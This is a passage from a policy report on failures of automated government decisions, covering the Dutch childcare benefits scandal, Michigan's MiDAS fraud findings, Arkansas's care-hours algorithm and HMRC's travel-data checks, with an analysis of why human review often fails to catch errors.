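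The agency's 2024 study used a sample of 600 childcare files that the model had selected, 100 for each of six outcomes. In the 100 files where officials had stopped the benefit, they had written to 92 parents for information, and 88 of those parents had not replied in full. The law required officials to send a reminder and let its deadline pass before they stopped a payment, but they had sent one to only six of the 88. In some of its procedures, the division stopped the benefit in the same letter that reminded the parent to reply. Thirty of the 100 parents later objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of them succeeded.

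These officials had more power than the Robodebt officers, who could not write to employers, but many of their decisions also rested on someone not replying, in this case a parent. Some parents had in fact replied. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën admitted that the division sometimes lost documents or failed to record them properly, and then wrongly corrected the benefit. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer, according to Amnesty International.

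Amnesty says selection immediately suspended benefit payments, but the official accounts describe a narrower effect. New applicants received nothing until an official had finished the review, which sometimes took several months. Parents who already had the benefit and had applied for an increase kept receiving the old amount during the review, and their payments stopped only when an official decided to stop them. New applicants on low incomes owed the nursery its full fee every month, so they could get into financial trouble before anyone had found an error.

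### €300 missing, €10,000 to repay

The rule the officials applied ignored the size of an error. If some information was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, the division could treat the whole application as unfounded. It then stopped the benefit and demanded back everything it had paid.

Suppose a single mother's childcare costs €11,000 in a year. The benefit covers €10,000, leaving her to pay €1,000. Two years later, an official asks for proof that she paid her share. She has bank statements for €700 but cannot document the other €300, perhaps because she paid the childminder in cash.

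| | In proportion | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that she can show (benefit plus own payments) | €10,700 | €10,700 |
| Costs that count towards the benefit | €10,700 | €0 |
| Benefit due | €9,727 | €0 |
| Amount to repay | €273 | €10,000 |

The proportional figure applies the original benefit rate, ten elevenths of the cost, to the costs she can show. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owes more than 36 times as much, even though she used the childcare and the money went to the childminder. Spread over two years, the debt comes to about €417 a month, which a parent on less than €20,000 a year is unlikely to have. The division could make the same demand for each year it examined.

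The state secretary confirmed that officials worked this way through October 2019. Amnesty adds that a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a contribution paid late, was enough to trigger it. Officials who thought the result absurd could do little, because the division interpreted the law as leaving no room to weigh the consequences, and until 2019 the courts agreed. The officials had the formal power to decide, and in many cases they acted before the money went out, but they believed they could not choose the outcome that fitted the facts.

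The division wanted the model to prevent large debts by catching errors early, but in the state secretary's assessment, the checks often led to large debts instead.

### Fraud teams, blacklist and the label of intent

Many parents came under suspicion without the risk model's involvement. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team known by its Dutch initials, CAF, to find "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others. When CAF suspected a childcare provider, the Benefits division could decide to check the parents who used it. Officials ran database queries to identify these parents, and people decided whom to check. The state secretary for finance stated that the CAF investigations did not use the risk model. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the division had been disproportionately harsh with 232 families.

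Staff also used nationality, and more directly than the model did. In July 2013 a staff member ordered a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities so that the division could see whether applications from any one group were rising. The authority could not establish whether the monthly queries ran, because an employee had deleted them. In another case, Amnesty reports, citing the authority's findings, that an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

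The division also recorded fraud signals in a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which became known as the tax authority's blacklist. An employee decided by hand which signals to enter. About half the people in the FSV were also put on the watch list, and nobody has been able to explain why the other half were not. Officials then examined every application or change from a person on the watch list, for a long period and under the same strict rule. Reviewers who handled cases from the model could also mark a parent for special handling, which sent all of that parent's later changes to manual review. The guidelines gave no firm instructions on when to do this. In the agency's sample, reviewers did it in 233 of 600 childcare files, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group.

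The division applied the most damaging label during debt collection. A parent who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan based on what she could afford, but the division refused if it attributed the debt to intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty, it applied this label automatically to parents whom it had marked as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 a year, without looking at what they had done. The state secretary acknowledged that officials had often given too little reason for the label, or had applied it too quickly once a debt passed a certain sum.

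The all-or-nothing rule turned the €300 shortfall of the mother in the example into a debt of €10,000, and a debt of that size could itself count as evidence of her bad intent. The label also gave the tax authority grounds to refuse to join a voluntary debt settlement. Collection could push families below the subsistence minimum. Of the 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected, 3,085 (about 12 per cent) ended with the label. For rent benefit, where the sums are smaller, the share was under 1 per cent. The division imposed formal fines in only 136 of the childcare cases.

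The division had a financial reason to keep looking for fraud, because it had to show that its controls recovered enough money to cover their cost. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the report on Dutch social security fraud policy by the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, similarly found that the proceeds of recovered benefits encouraged agencies to look for fraud even where there was none.

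### Why the courts upheld the rule

Parents could file an objection with the division, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. The 93,000 selections for childcare and rent benefit led to only 3,700 objections and 334 appeals. Until October 2019, the Council of State upheld the rule in the cases that reached it.

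The judges relied on two provisions. The Childcare Act reimburses costs that a parent has incurred, and they held that a parent who could not prove she had paid all of them had not established a right to any benefit. The general Act on income-dependent benefits makes the parent liable for the whole sum to be recovered, which they took to mean that nobody could reduce it. On that reading, neither a parent's hardship nor the amount she could not prove she had paid was legally relevant.

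The judges also had reason to think that the legislature had wanted the law applied strictly. Dutch social security statutes generally contain a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when it would have an unreasonable result. The government left one out of the benefits Act against the advice of the Council of State itself, which also advises on bills and had warned that serious injustices could follow. The government's explanation of the bill put the financial risk of wrong estimates on the people who received the benefit.

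On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned both readings. It held that the division could set the benefit according to the costs a parent had shown, and had to weigh the consequences for the parent before recovering the full amount. Parliament had not amended either provision in the meantime, so if the text allowed proportionate decisions in 2019, it had allowed them before. Some legal scholars have argued this, while others put more of the blame on the statute, which they consider draconian. The 2024 inquiry blamed parliament, the government and the courts. It concluded that the administrative courts had known about the policy's devastating results and ignored them.

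Dutch judges had full legal authority to review the cases of parents who appealed, but they applied the same rule as the officials, which allowed the agency to continue. In Australia, tribunal members found debts based on averaged income unlawful, but the department continued anyway.

### The harm

In December 2020, Parliament's first inquiry into the affair called it an unprecedented injustice. A common estimate at the time was 26,000 affected parents. By mid-2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 had come forward as victims, though the agency had yet to assess many of their claims. Families lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke up. Those the agency accused lived with being called fraudsters, often for years, while they tried to find out what they had done wrong.

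Statistics Netherlands at first counted 1,115 cases in which the authorities had placed a child of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020. A later count exceeded 2,000, as more parents were recognised as victims. These counts do not show how many of the children would have stayed at home without the scandal. When the statisticians compared affected families with similar ones, they did not find that the benefit debts had, on average, made placements more likely, though the debts could still have done so for individual families.

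The cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on 15 January 2021 over the first inquiry's findings, and the government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens. In 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for the blacklist. The data protection authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that the tax authority had misled his investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. In July 2017, for example, the tax authority told them that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities. The director of the Benefits division withdrew that statement in April 2019.

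### Did the algorithm cause the injustice?

Considerable evidence supports the account that a discriminatory algorithm accused innocent people. The model raised the scores of people without Dutch citizenship and concentrated checks on single parents and the poor. Officials then reviewed the selected cases, and they cut or stopped most of the benefits they looked at. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën accepted that people with the highest scores had a greater chance of a large correction, because officials applied the law so strictly afterwards. The 2024 inquiry also found that staff had used indicators without statistical relevance and had not corrected the model for bias.

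The other account is that the law and the way officials applied it caused the harm, and that the model selected some of the victims. The best evidence comes from parents whom the model did not select. By early 2024 the agency had recognised as victims about 5,500 of the 80,000 people the model selected. That is about a fifth of the early estimate of 26,000 affected parents, and a smaller share of the later, higher counts. The CAF investigations reached families without any risk score. The Act dates from 2005, eight years before the model.

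The agency's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, compared 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 that officials had checked simply because the benefit was large. It found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. They had phoned the parent or a third party slightly more often in those cases, 96 times against 77. Excluding parents chosen for the study because they were known victims, the agency had recognised 146 of 500 parents in the model group and 145 of 500 in the other group as victims. Because the researchers selected files by outcome, these figures do not show how common injustice was in either group. They do suggest that, among cases with similar outcomes, it made little difference how a parent had been selected.

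The agency was examining itself, although two outside professors checked the method. Its staff recorded which steps officials had taken and did not judge whether the decisions were right. The finding of "no harsher than other checks" is modest because the other checks were harsh too. In the comparison group, officials had reminded 14 of the 197 parents who had not fully answered a letter. The study also could not show whether the model had picked people fairly, which was the data protection authority's main concern.

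The second account explains the severity better. With the model and a proportionate rule, the mother who lacked proof of €300 would have faced an intrusive check and a bill of €273. With the all-or-nothing rule but no model, she would still have owed €10,000 if officials had checked her because her benefit was large or they suspected her childminder. Amnesty, which makes the strongest case against the algorithm, does not claim that the algorithm caused all the harm. But the first account is needed to explain why the burden fell so heavily on certain people. A parent whom the division checked partly because she was not Dutch suffered discrimination even if the official found nothing wrong.

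The two causes were also linked. Officials applying the strict rule recorded applications with small gaps as incorrect, and staff trained the model on such records, so the rule's harshness influenced whom the model selected next. A fairer rule would have changed the scores as well as the debts, though nobody can now measure by how much. The agency has concluded that it cannot reconstruct why the model selected a particular application, so parents will probably never learn whether their nationality affected their score.

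## Where else did automated government decisions fail in the same way?

It is hard to tell from Robodebt and the Dutch scandal how many errors a working human check would have caught, but two other cases give a rough idea. Michigan rechecked fraud findings that software had made alone and others in which staff had played some part. Britain's tax authority ran one anti-fraud exercise first with an employment check and then without it. In a third case, Arkansas used software to set disabled people's hours of home care. Nobody could count its errors in the same way because there was no official record of how much care a person needed.

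### Michigan: fraud findings by software alone

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system to issue fraud findings without an employee's involvement. The system, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost US$47 million, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The agency also ran it on six years of old claims, some from 2007.

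MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. If the two differed, it sent questions to the claimant's online account, and failing to reply could lead to a fraud finding. Claimants alleged in federal court that the software also spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. As with Robodebt's averaging, someone who truthfully reported a week without income could then appear to have lied. The agency added penalties and interest to the benefits it wanted back, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

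Fraud means that a person misled the agency on purpose, and a mismatch between two records cannot show that. The employer may have made the mistake, or the claimant may have misread a question. Until the agency adopted MiDAS, an employee had to consider these possibilities before it accused anyone. The agency then made accusations in tens of thousands of cases without that review.

Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits in Michigan from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency notified him that he had intentionally misled it and owed US$19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He objected on time through the agency's website, and the agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It cleared him that September,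 after finally reviewing the information he had submitted. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, did not object at first because the notices had gone to an online account he no longer used. The agency billed him more than US$8,000, took his tax refunds and initially rejected his appeal as late, but later decided in his favour.

The error rate depends on which cases the state reviewed. The first review, in 2016, covered findings that the computer had made alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that the state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a review of the rest and said that running a fully automated system had broken federal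 law.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This error rate was much lower than in cases the computer decided alone, though nearly half of the accusations involving staff were still wrong. The comparison is imperfect because staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

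The completed review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a penalty and nobody had appealed. It overturned nearly 70 per cent of them, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Two other figures seem to conflict with this. WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017) reports 44,000 falsely accused people, but the cases involved only 49,910 people, so 44,000 is almost certainly the number of overturned cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 85 per cent, which probably applies to the computer-only cases. If the agency reversed 47.5 per cent of the 28,000 cases with staff involvement and 85 per cent of the others, the overall rate would be about 68 per cent, close to the official one.

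A reversal meant that the agency no longer alleged fraud. Some of these people may still have received too much by mistake, so the figures measure false accusations, not how many people owed nothing.

### What Michigan changed

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A state audit the following April found that it still needed to give people a better explanation of why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to be bound by its new practices, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It refunded US$20.8 million that year. In October, WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) reported officials'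 assurance that a person now had to be involved before the agency charged anyone with fraud.

The legislature also wrote the requirement into Michigan's Employment Security Act, which now bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent has to examine the facts and independently conclude that the person acted wilfully. This is stricter than requiring an employee to approve the result, because the employee has to decide the question of intent, which the software did not assess. The 47.5 per cent reversal rate suggests the legislature had reason to specify what the employee must do, and not only to require that one be involved.

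Compensation took much longer. Bauserman, Broe and a third man, Karl Williams, sued the agency for violating their right under the state constitution to notice and a hearing before it took their property. A lower court dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that they had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019 for Bauserman and Broe, but not for Williams, ruling that the six-month limit ran from the day the agency took the money, not the day it sent the notice. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for such a violation. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create that right. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an older test, under which judges could sometimes allow damages, and would have refused them in this case. No court decided whether the agency had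 violated the constitution, because the state settled that October for US$20 million. In December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced plans to replace its "antiquated" computer system, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

### Arkansas: nurses who could no longer set the hours

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for attendants who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. In Arkansas, a nurse used to visit each person and decide how many hours of help they needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services gave that decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into "Resource Utilization Groups" based on their answers to a long questionnaire. The group determined the hours. Nurses still visited and filled in the questionnaire but could no longer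 change the result, so the decision was automated under this report's definitions.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, both lost approved care that year, according to a 2016 order by federal judge D.P. Marshall. Ledgerwood and others challenged the new rule in the state courts. They alleged that the switch had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average and left them without enough care, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

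The 43 per cent figure comes from the plaintiffs and measures how far their hours fell. It is often cited as the algorithm's error rate, but it would be one only if the nurses' earlier figures had all been right. There is a reasonable argument for a formula, since two nurses can allot different hours to people with the same needs and a state with a fixed budget may want consistency. But no document can establish how much help a person with cerebral palsy needs, as a payslip can establish what someone earned in a given week. Deciding that takes judgement, and the department had removed the people who exercised it.

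The version of the software in use also contained mistakes. It did not account for diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. A nurse who knew the patient's diagnosis might well have noticed that the hours looked too low, but she could not see how the software had calculated them or change them. The mistakes came to light only during the lawsuit, when experts compared the code with the method it was supposed to follow.

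The state circuit court temporarily blocked the rule, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 the circuit court struck the rule down because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling protected the plaintiffs, but it did not require the state to give the decision back to nurses or bar the department from adopting another formula after proper notice.

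### Britain: child benefit and the flights nobody took

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents normally qualify only while they live in the United Kingdom, but some move abroad without telling HMRC, which may have no further contact with a family until the child is 16. In 2024, HMRC started looking for these parents in travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The most detailed account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

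The Home Office compared child benefit claimants with airline passenger data and reported those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The data had known gaps. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so people who cancelled at the last minute appeared to have left. The comparison covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared not to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish residence.

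In the pilot, experienced compliance staff looked up each person in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax, because someone still on a British payroll had probably not emigrated. Staff had to use some judgement, since a pension or a company director's salary can continue after a person moves abroad. They dropped the cases in which the records pointed to continuing work in Britain. For the others, HMRC stopped the benefit at once and wrote to ask for proof of residence.

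HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025 and moved the payroll check to the end of the process. In November a minister told Parliament that the aim had been "to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). The National Audit Office reports that HMRC moved the check because experienced staff were not available in time and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead. Staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment or a senior official responsible for the exercise as a whole.

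Two other changes made things worse. The Home Office data now covered absences over five years instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after it had begun. HMRC also sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with 73 questions. At the peak in late October, it opened more than 5,000 enquiries in a week. By then it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants, including a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

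### How many families HMRC wrongly stopped

The best current figure is about 14,400 as of 27 July, according to a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). About 9,300 people, or 39 per cent, had been found ineligible, and about 100 cases were still open. Northern Ireland fared worst, because people there often fly out of the UK and return through Dublin and across the land border. HMRC confirmed that 744 of the 826 claimants it had investigated there (90 per cent) were eligible.

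Earlier counts differ widely. In January 2026 Marks reported that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 people, or 71 per cent, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. In March he corrected this to about 13,700, and the number then rose as people asked HMRC to reconsider. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a figure of "over 8000", which appears to leave out everyone the late payroll check cleared.

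HMRC may have miscounted both the eligible and the ineligible. It let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in Britain, so it may have cleared some who did not. It also ended the benefit of people who did not reply. According to Civil Service World, Marks told MPs in January that HMRC regarded the people in about 5,600 unanswered cases as having left the country. A failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Robodebt, because these parents had just lost a regular payment and had a strong reason to object, but some letters must have gone missing. The Detail reports that HMRC later reversed about 14 per cent of the pilot's findings that people were ineligible.

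The National Audit Office's comparison of the pilot with the rollout, as of April 2026, gives some idea of how much the payroll check mattered.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches that HMRC investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before HMRC stopped payments | 5,327 (22%), after HMRC stopped payments |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
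| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The check would have spared about 5,300 families. A further 8,800 would have lost their benefit for a time anyway, since payroll records do not cover self-employed people or parents without work. Even in the pilot, when experienced staff did the check, HMRC stopped payments to 1,411 eligible claimants, 39 per cent of those whose benefit it suspended. Dropping the check was a serious mistake, but so was stopping payments before asking the parent anything, which HMRC had done from the start.

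### What HMRC restored

HMRC acted within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025, trained its new staff to do a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November had automatically resumed 5,327 payments. It apologised, backdated the benefit, and gave people four more weeks to reply. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63.

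HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, with the payroll check restored as the first step. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC stops any payment, and they have to supply two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC also added ferry and rail data, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who travel to the Republic of Ireland. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reported that the parents in almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, so more than half were still eligible, but parents who answer the letter now keep receiving payments during the enquiry.

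HMRC had estimated savings of £366 million over five years but now expects less. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to look for absences over a longer period, with safeguards against enquiries into absences that came before the family's claim. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a further parliamentary inquiry, which took written evidence until July.

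### What the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end anyone's benefit, because a member of staff had taken each of those steps. That claim matters because UK data protection law has special rules for fully automated decisions.

Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation used to give people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions were decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or explicitly agreed to by the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, replaced the article. The general prohibition now applies only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or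 ethnic origin. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

The change is smaller for government agencies than for companies, because legislation could already authorise an agency to automate. But the old article prohibited automated decisions with some exceptions, while the new rules allow them by default and rely on the person to object. This moves much of the human role to after the decision, when payments may already have stopped.

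The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. In HMRC's first rollout, a temporary worker could suspend a family's benefit based on a travel match, without the payroll record that might have contradicted it. Whether that was meaningful involvement is open to argument, and the National Audit Office reported HMRC's position without ruling on it. The safeguards would have applied only if it was not meaningful, and even then they might have added little, because families already received a letter, could send evidence to a member of staff and could appeal, and HMRC still wrongly stopped about 14,400 payments.

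### What the three cases share and where they differ

In each case the agency took the decision away from someone who could consider something the computer could not. In Michigan an employee could judge whether the claimant had meant to deceive, in Arkansas a nurse knew the patient, and in Britain a compliance officer could interpret the payroll record. People then lost money or care before anyone had heard their side, and they had to get the decision reversed themselves.

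Staff had a different role in each system. Michigan's software made findings without any employee involved. Arkansas's nurses collected the answers to a questionnaire but could not change the hours of care. British staff formally made every decision and could have decided differently, but they lacked the evidence that would have given them a reason to. A ban on solely automated decisions would plainly cover Michigan, but it would cover Arkansas only if filling in a questionnaire did not count as human involvement. On HMRC's account, it would not cover Britain.

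Britain also corrected its mistakes much faster. HMRC already held the records that cleared 5,327 families, so it could restore their payments without waiting for them to prove anything. Michigan had to reopen files one by one and finished two years after it switched off automatic findings, while patients in Arkansas had to persuade a court.

Michigan's correction is more secure than HMRC's. Michigan's agency would need a change in the law to return to automatic fraud findings, while HMRC restored its payroll check by choice and could move it again. The cross-government board approved wider use of the travel data in July 2025, based on a pilot that included the check. HMRC did not mention that its staff had decided in May to drop it. The approval did not require HMRC to report changes made after the pilot, but the board has since started asking agencies once a year whether they have changed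 anything.

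## Why does human review so often fail to catch the system's errors?

Staff formally made every decision in HMRC's child benefit exercise and were involved in many of Michigan's false fraud accusations, yet they did not stop the errors. Reviewers catch errors only if they have the means and a reason to look for them. They also add errors whenever they change a correct result.

### How a check stops working

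Officials sometimes have too many cases to check properly. An official who has to clear 100 in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to ring an employer, so even a careful official will miss errors that only an outside document would reveal. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites experiments in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on a computer's recommendation. An agency can create this problem without cutting jobs, because software produces cases faster than officers did, as in Robodebt.

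Reviewers also fail when they cannot see what a result is based on. In the Netherlands, for example, officials did not know why the model had picked a family. Experiments suggest that explaining the score may not solve this problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reviews studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and another in which people who could see how an algorithm worked became worse at spotting its mistakes. An explanation describes how the system reached its result, but the reviewer needs something independent to compare the result with, such as a payslip.

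Arkansas's nurses and Australia's aged care assessors met the people affected but had no power to change the outcome. If officials can override the system but only with a supervisor's signature, accepting its result is the quicker way to finish a case.

Career pressure also discourages officials from overriding the system. They can blame the system if they accept a wrong result, but have only their own judgement to defend them if they override a right one. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes how people readily hand responsibility for an outcome to the system that recommended it, and how those who expect to answer for their decisions examine more information and show less automation bias. Targets can undo the effect of this accountability. The Dutch Benefits division had to cover the cost of its controls, which gave officials little reason to search for evidence in a parent's favour.

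In other cases the software goes straight from a flag to a decision, even though the procedure or the statute requires a person to review the flag first. Australian jobseekers lost payments this way. Agency staff may not notice, because a skipped review leaves no file.

Finally, an agency might review a decision only if the person affected complains. Green objects that this puts the burden on people after they have been harmed, and that many of them lack the knowledge or means to request a review. Michigan reviewed penalties that nobody had appealed and overturned most of them, which gives a rough idea of how many errors such a system misses.

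### What review adds, in numbers

Whether a check is worth having depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the system's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong results that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of right results that reviewers wrongly change. After review, the share of wrong results is:

remaining error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers correct 20 per cent of the errors, so 80 remain. They also change 2 per cent of the 900 correct results, which adds 18 new errors. The total is now 98, so reviewing all 1,000 cases has cut the error rate only from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent.

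The table gives the remaining error for the same system with better and worse reviewers.

| | w = 0% | w = 2% | w = 5% | w = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 20% | 8.0% | 9.8% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| c = 50% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| c = 80% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% |

Human review reduces error only when reviewers correct more results than they spoil. This means that *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* is the share of its right results that they spoil. If the system errs in 10 per cent of cases, *c* has to be more than nine times *w*, so reviewers who correct four in five errors but spoil one in ten right results leave more errors than before. If the system errs in 1 per cent of cases, *c* has to be more than 99 times *w*, which few reviewers could manage. If it errs in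 half of all cases, *c* only has to exceed *w*.

An agency therefore gains most by sending reviewers the doubtful cases. Suppose the system handles 200 of the 1,000 cases badly and makes 80 errors in them, while the other 800 contain 20. If the same mediocre reviewers see only the 200, they correct 16 errors and add two or three. The overall error rate falls to about 8.6 per cent, with a fifth of the work. If they spent five times as long on each file, they might well correct half the errors they see, which would lower the rate to about 6.2 per cent. To select these cases, the agency has to know where its system is weak. HMRC knew its flight data had gaps but did not use that knowledge to sort the cases.

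Skipped steps and powerless reviewers both make *c* zero. A reviewer who applies the same mistaken rule as the software also has a *c* of zero for that mistake, however long they spend on the file. The officers in Robodebt's manual phase and the Dutch officials who applied the all-or-nothing rule were in this position.

When review depends on a complaint, *c* is the share of wronged people who complain and win. In the Dutch agency's sample of 100 stopped benefits, 21 parents challenged the decision and won. If all 100 decisions were wrong, *c* was 21 per cent. If some were right, it was higher, but the study did not judge whether any were.

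The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but cutting off a family's income by mistake usually does far more harm than paying a family a little too much. Suppose a wrongful cut counts ten times as heavily as a wrongful payment, and reviewers look only at proposed cuts. If the system has a 10 per cent error rate, *c* then needs to be just over nine tenths of *w* for review to reduce harm. The reviewers described above, who barely changed the error rate, would easily pass that test. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but any large factor favours a check on decisions that take money away.

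### What people do with a computer's advice

Experiments give some idea of *c* and *w* in practice. Researchers have found both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even when it is right. The same reviewer can show both tendencies.

The largest experiment on professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were drawn from 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well, so they had a reason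 to choose carefully.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Although the researchers told each group which kind of model it had, the professionals followed the two models equally often. Those without a model slightly favoured women, those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's summary of the work, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

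Yet these people often did not follow the model. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, and they did no better with a model than without. Their own preferences for men or women, Germans or Italians, influenced their choices just as much with a model as without one. They rejected much of the good advice and still absorbed some of the bias in the bad advice, so in the formula *c* was low and *w* was high.

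Interviews with 13 participants suggest why. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and asked for guidance on when to override the system. Hiring for a simulated job is quite different from deciding a benefit claim, but benefits officials probably have at least as strong a reason to follow their agency's line, and they rarely hear what happened to the families whose claims they decided.

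Other experiments also show that people follow advice they already agree with. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. An officer who relies on intuition will therefore correct a faulty system if that intuition is sound, but ignore a fair one if it is prejudiced.

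Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In another experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of the prediction's supposed source. When the researchers repeated the test on civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare scandal, they did not find this bias. Publicity about discrimination may have made the officials more careful, in which case their caution could fade.

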